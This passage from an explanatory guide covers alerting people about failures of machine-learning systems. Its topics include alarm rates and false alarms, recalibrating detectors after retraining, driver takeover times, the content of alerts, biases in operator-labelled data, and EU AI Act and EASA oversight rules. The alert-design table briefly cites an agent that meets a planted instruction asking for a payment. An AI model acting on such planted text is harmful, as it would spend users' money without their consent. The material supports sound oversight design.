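If the fallback handles f = 70% of cases correctly, operators who respond in time get q = 90% right, and they answer r = 60% of alerts in time, alerting them raises the success rate by 12 percentage points. If hurried operators get only 60% right, alerting them lowers it by 6 points, and faster responses would increase the loss. A remote operator who sees the same blurred image as the car is unlikely to do better than the fallback.

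### How many alarms one detector raises

Suppose a system handles 10,000 inputs a day and fails on 1% of them. Its detector has 95% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. The table shows a day's alarms before and after a round of retraining that halves the failures.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 50 |
| Real alarms | 95 | 47.5 |
| False alarms | 495 | 497.5 |
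| All alarms | 590 | 545 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| Time between alarms | 2.4 minutes | 2.6 minutes |

Retraining hardly changes the number of alarms because most of them come from harmless inputs, which are as common as before. If each alarm takes a minute to check, the operator's work falls from 9.8 hours a day to 9.1, and the operator catches about half as many failures per hour.

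Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades. They usually judge their alarm systems against EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association whose fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives the guide's benchmark as 144 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, and lists industry averages of 900 to 2,000 a day. The magazine Chemical Engineering reports that EEMUA 191 and two later standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, put the most an operator can manage over the long term at 12 new alarms an hour. The detector above raises about 25 an hour, roughly twice that limit.

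These limits are based largely on the experience of the companies that helped write the guidance. They are also meant for control-room staff, whose job includes watching for alarms, so a driver can probably cope with far fewer. The benchmark is at least achievable. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, a 2005 survey of 37 operator consoles, found that about a third stayed below one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation, and about another quarter had one or two.

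Alarms can arrive much faster than the average rate for short periods. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation* gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an *alarm flood*, a rate beyond what an operator can manage. If the 590 alarms arrived independently, a flood would occur about once every two days. But real failures cluster. For example, one bank of fog could set off an alarm at every sign along a road.

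To meet the benchmark of 144 alarms a day with 95% recall, the detector could raise only 49 false alarms, so its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.5%. Few detectors can do this without losing recall, so a team usually has to decide which flags reach a person.

A simulated warning system for cancer patients shows how that choice can go wrong. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* predicted nine symptoms and set each alarm to sound before 10% of treatments. Together, the alarms preceded 35.7% of treatments. The study then tried two ways of reducing the total to 10%. Giving every symptom an equal quota made the alarms more reliable but caught fewer deteriorations. Using a single risk threshold of 41% for all symptoms produced no alarms for anxiety and nausea, which worsened least often. A single threshold can also leave a rare failure family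 without alarms, so a team should reserve some alarms for any family that could cause serious harm.

### Resetting the detector after retraining

A detector's probabilities depend on how common failures were in its training data. If the team halves the failure rate without updating the detector, the probabilities become too high. For example, an input rated 40% likely to fail has odds of 2 to 3, and halving those odds gives 1 to 3, or 25%. If the team alerts the operator at 30% or more, that input should no longer trigger an alert.

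This correction assumes that retraining removed failures evenly across causes. Suppose half of the 100 daily failures were in fog, where the detector's recall was 99%, and half had other causes, where it was 91%. If retraining removes all the fog failures, the system fails half as often, but overall recall drops from 95% to 91%, and missed failures fall only from 5 to 4.5 a day.

After each round of retraining, the team therefore also has to retrain and recalibrate the detector. It has to update the alert text as well, because a message that gives a one-in-six chance of failure would be wrong by a factor of two in the example above.

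### How quickly people take over

Researchers have studied alerts most closely in cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on handovers of control to the driver. They define takeover time as the interval from the request to take over until the driver's first conscious input, such as a clear movement of the steering wheel or brake. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 cases, in which average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72.

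The mean is a poor guide to design because a minority of drivers take much longer. Times also vary with conditions. In one experiment, young drivers took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic, while a phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds. Most of the research uses simulators, but four vehicle manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers with an average of only 1.14 seconds, possibly because those drivers were watching the road more closely than a typical owner would.

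An operator can respond quickly but poorly. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites studies in which distraction and poor understanding of the situation affected how well drivers took over, regardless of how quickly they responded. Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds to take over, and one of the earliest found that drivers still had low awareness of their surroundings. Across the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended time was 5 to 15 seconds. On average, it included a takeover time of 2.65 seconds and another 6 seconds after the driver's first input.

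The total is about 8.7 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 240 metres. If the sign reader flags a sign as unreadable from 80 metres away, the car passes the sign 2.9 seconds later. An alert alone would come too late, so the car should start slowing at once while it prompts the driver.

Takeover requests can also come too early. Liang and colleagues found that giving drivers more time than they need improves outcomes up to a point, after which extra time worsens them. Some drivers mistake an early request for a false alarm because nothing seems wrong yet. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. This requires reliable real-time predictions, and they describe eye-tracking and physiological measures as still emerging.

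### When most alarms are false

People stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong, although the size of the effect is uncertain. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. That figure doesn't show how many alarms they ignored or how many of those mattered.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether drivers respond less to less reliable warnings. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watched road scenes with warning sounds that were sometimes wrong. When the researchers added false alarms, participants ignored the warnings regardless of how reliable they were. Some earlier simulator studies had found that drivers responded less as reliability fell, while others found similar responses at different false alarm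 rates.

Even a moderate loss of operator attention can make a higher threshold the better choice. If operators act on half of the 590 alarms, they deal with about 47 of the 100 failures. Suppose a higher threshold lowers recall to 70% and the false alarm rate to 0.5%. The operators then receive about 120 alarms, more than half of them real. If they act on 90% of these, they deal with 63 failures, even though the detector finds fewer than before.

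*Automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, creates the opposite risk. Before retraining, the detector in the example leaves 9,410 inputs unflagged, only 5 of which are failures. Anyone who checks the unflagged inputs will look at almost 1,900 for each failure found, and most people will soon stop checking. After retraining, the figure rises to almost 3,800. One simulator study cited by the hazard-warning researchers found a benefit from false alarms, because drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

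### What an alert should contain

Under IChemE's definition, an alarm indicates a problem that requires the operator to act. A message that requires no action belongs in a log. When action is needed, the alert should cover what the detector flagged, how sure it is, what the system is doing meanwhile, and what the person should do. Two examples:

| Part of the alert | Car that can't read a sign | Agent that finds a planted instruction |
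|---|---|---|
| What the detector flagged | The camera image, with the sign outlined | The suspicious passage and the payment it requests |
| How sure it is | About 1 in 3 alerts like this is a real misreading | About 1 in 2 alerts like this is a real attack |
| What the system is doing | Slowing to 30 km/h and looking for the next sign | Holding the payment while it finishes the other work |
| What the person should do | Enter the limit, or the car stays at 30 km/h | Approve the payment, or the agent cancels it |

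The first row matters because *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a 2025 review, lists confusion about what triggered an alarm as one cause of alarm fatigue. The operator also needs the original material, because if the agent summarizes a suspicious email, the text planted in it may influence the summary.

Frequencies such as "1 in 3" are easier to check against the log than a label like "high risk". The team should calculate them separately for each type of alert, since an average over fog and sticker alerts may be wrong for both. The last row includes what happens if nobody answers, so the operator knows whether waiting is safe.

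To limit automation bias, the alert can ask the driver what the sign says before showing the model's reading.

### Log, slow down, ask or stop

Only some flags justify interrupting a person. If a flag is weak and a mistake would do little harm, the system can log it and continue. It can slow down when that makes the situation safer and is easy to reverse. An agent can do this by continuing to read while holding back any action it can't undo, such as sending an email. The system should ask a person when they can do better than the fallback and have time to answer, and it should stop when the possible harm is severe or nobody responds to a serious alert.

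Slowing down also gives the person more time. At 50 km/h, the car in the earlier example would have 5.8 seconds before the sign instead of 2.9. Stopping requires a safe place, because a car halted in a motorway lane may be in more danger than one that misread a sign.

Grading the responses by score can bring the number of driver alerts below the EEMUA benchmark of 144 a day. Suppose that 110 of the 590 daily flags have high scores and that 70 of these are real failures. The car slows for all 590 but alerts the driver only about the 110, so 64% of the alerts are real. The other 480 flags include 25 real failures that the car has to handle by slowing down, so this division is acceptable only if slowing down works well for those failures.

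### Operators' decisions as training data

Each answer from an operator can become a labelled example. When a driver corrects "80" to "30", the team gets a failure image with the correct label. If the driver instead confirms the model's reading, the alert was a false alarm, and the team can use it to retrain the detector. The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse overrides, and to use patterns of disagreement in monitoring and training. The team then sorts new failures into families, as it did with the first collection.

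These labels are a biased sample because operators see only what the detector flags. Suppose that in one week the sign reader fails on 100 foggy signs and 20 signs with stickers, and the detector flags 95 of the foggy signs and 4 of the signs with stickers. Signs with stickers account for 17% of the failures but only 4% of those in the operators' records. A team that weights its next training set by those records will add mostly foggy signs. Retraining the detector on the same records repeats the bias, so it may continue to miss stickers.

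The records also overstate the detector's recall. The only failures in them are those the detector flagged, so recall calculated from the records is 100%, while the true figure is 99 out of 120, or 82.5%.

The remedy is to have someone label a random sample of unflagged inputs, but missed failures are rare. In the example with 10,000 inputs a day, checking 200 of the 9,410 unflagged inputs each day would find one failure about every nine days. The team can find more by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. Suppose that the 500 inputs closest to it contain 3 of the 5 missed failures. Checking 150 of those and 50 of the other unflagged inputs would find almost one failure a day.

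Uneven sampling creates a new bias unless the team weights the failures it finds. Each failure from the band near the threshold counts as 500/150, or about 3.3, failures, and each one from the rest counts as 8,910/50, or about 178. The second weight is so large that a single failure from the rest changes the estimate greatly, and the team would find one only about once in three months. Accident reports, driver complaints and a map of known speed limits can reveal other failures that the detector did not flag.

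Operators' labels can also be wrong. A tired driver may confirm whatever the car suggests, and the team would then train the model on its own mistake. To estimate how often this happens, the team can have a second person label a sample without seeing the model's answer. When an operator intervenes, the team also can't observe what would have happened otherwise. If a pilot stops a taxiing aircraft after an alert, nobody learns whether it would have left the runway, so the team should mark that case as uncertain or replay it in a simulator.

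### What the law and aviation guidance require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some uses in hiring and policing as well as safety components of some regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to override the output and stop the system in a safe state. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations using such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

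These duties cover information and authority in some detail, but Article 14 sets no minimum response time or limit on alarms. Still, a system that raises 590 alarms a day could hardly count as one a person can oversee effectively. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among those requirements, so an alert is no substitute for fixing a known failure.

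None of this applies yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as employment and law enforcement, and in August 2027 for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which Parliament and the Council adopted this summer, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For a team that retrains regularly, whether it has to comply may depend on whether regulators treat retraining as such a change.

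Aviation has its own law, but the 2026 regulation requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a first set of detailed specifications in November 2025. According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to incorporate the framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

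In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described the specifications as proposed. EASA calls for a workable human role that covers training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery, and warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. Software tools may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies their output. An operator who clears an alarm every 2.4 minutes would have trouble meeting that standard.

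EASA's guidance on machine learning is also moving towards operations with less human involvement. The latest draft of its concept paper (EASA, 2026) covers advanced automation in which the person may be remote or absent. When nobody is there to answer an alert, the automatic fallback has to be safe without human help.
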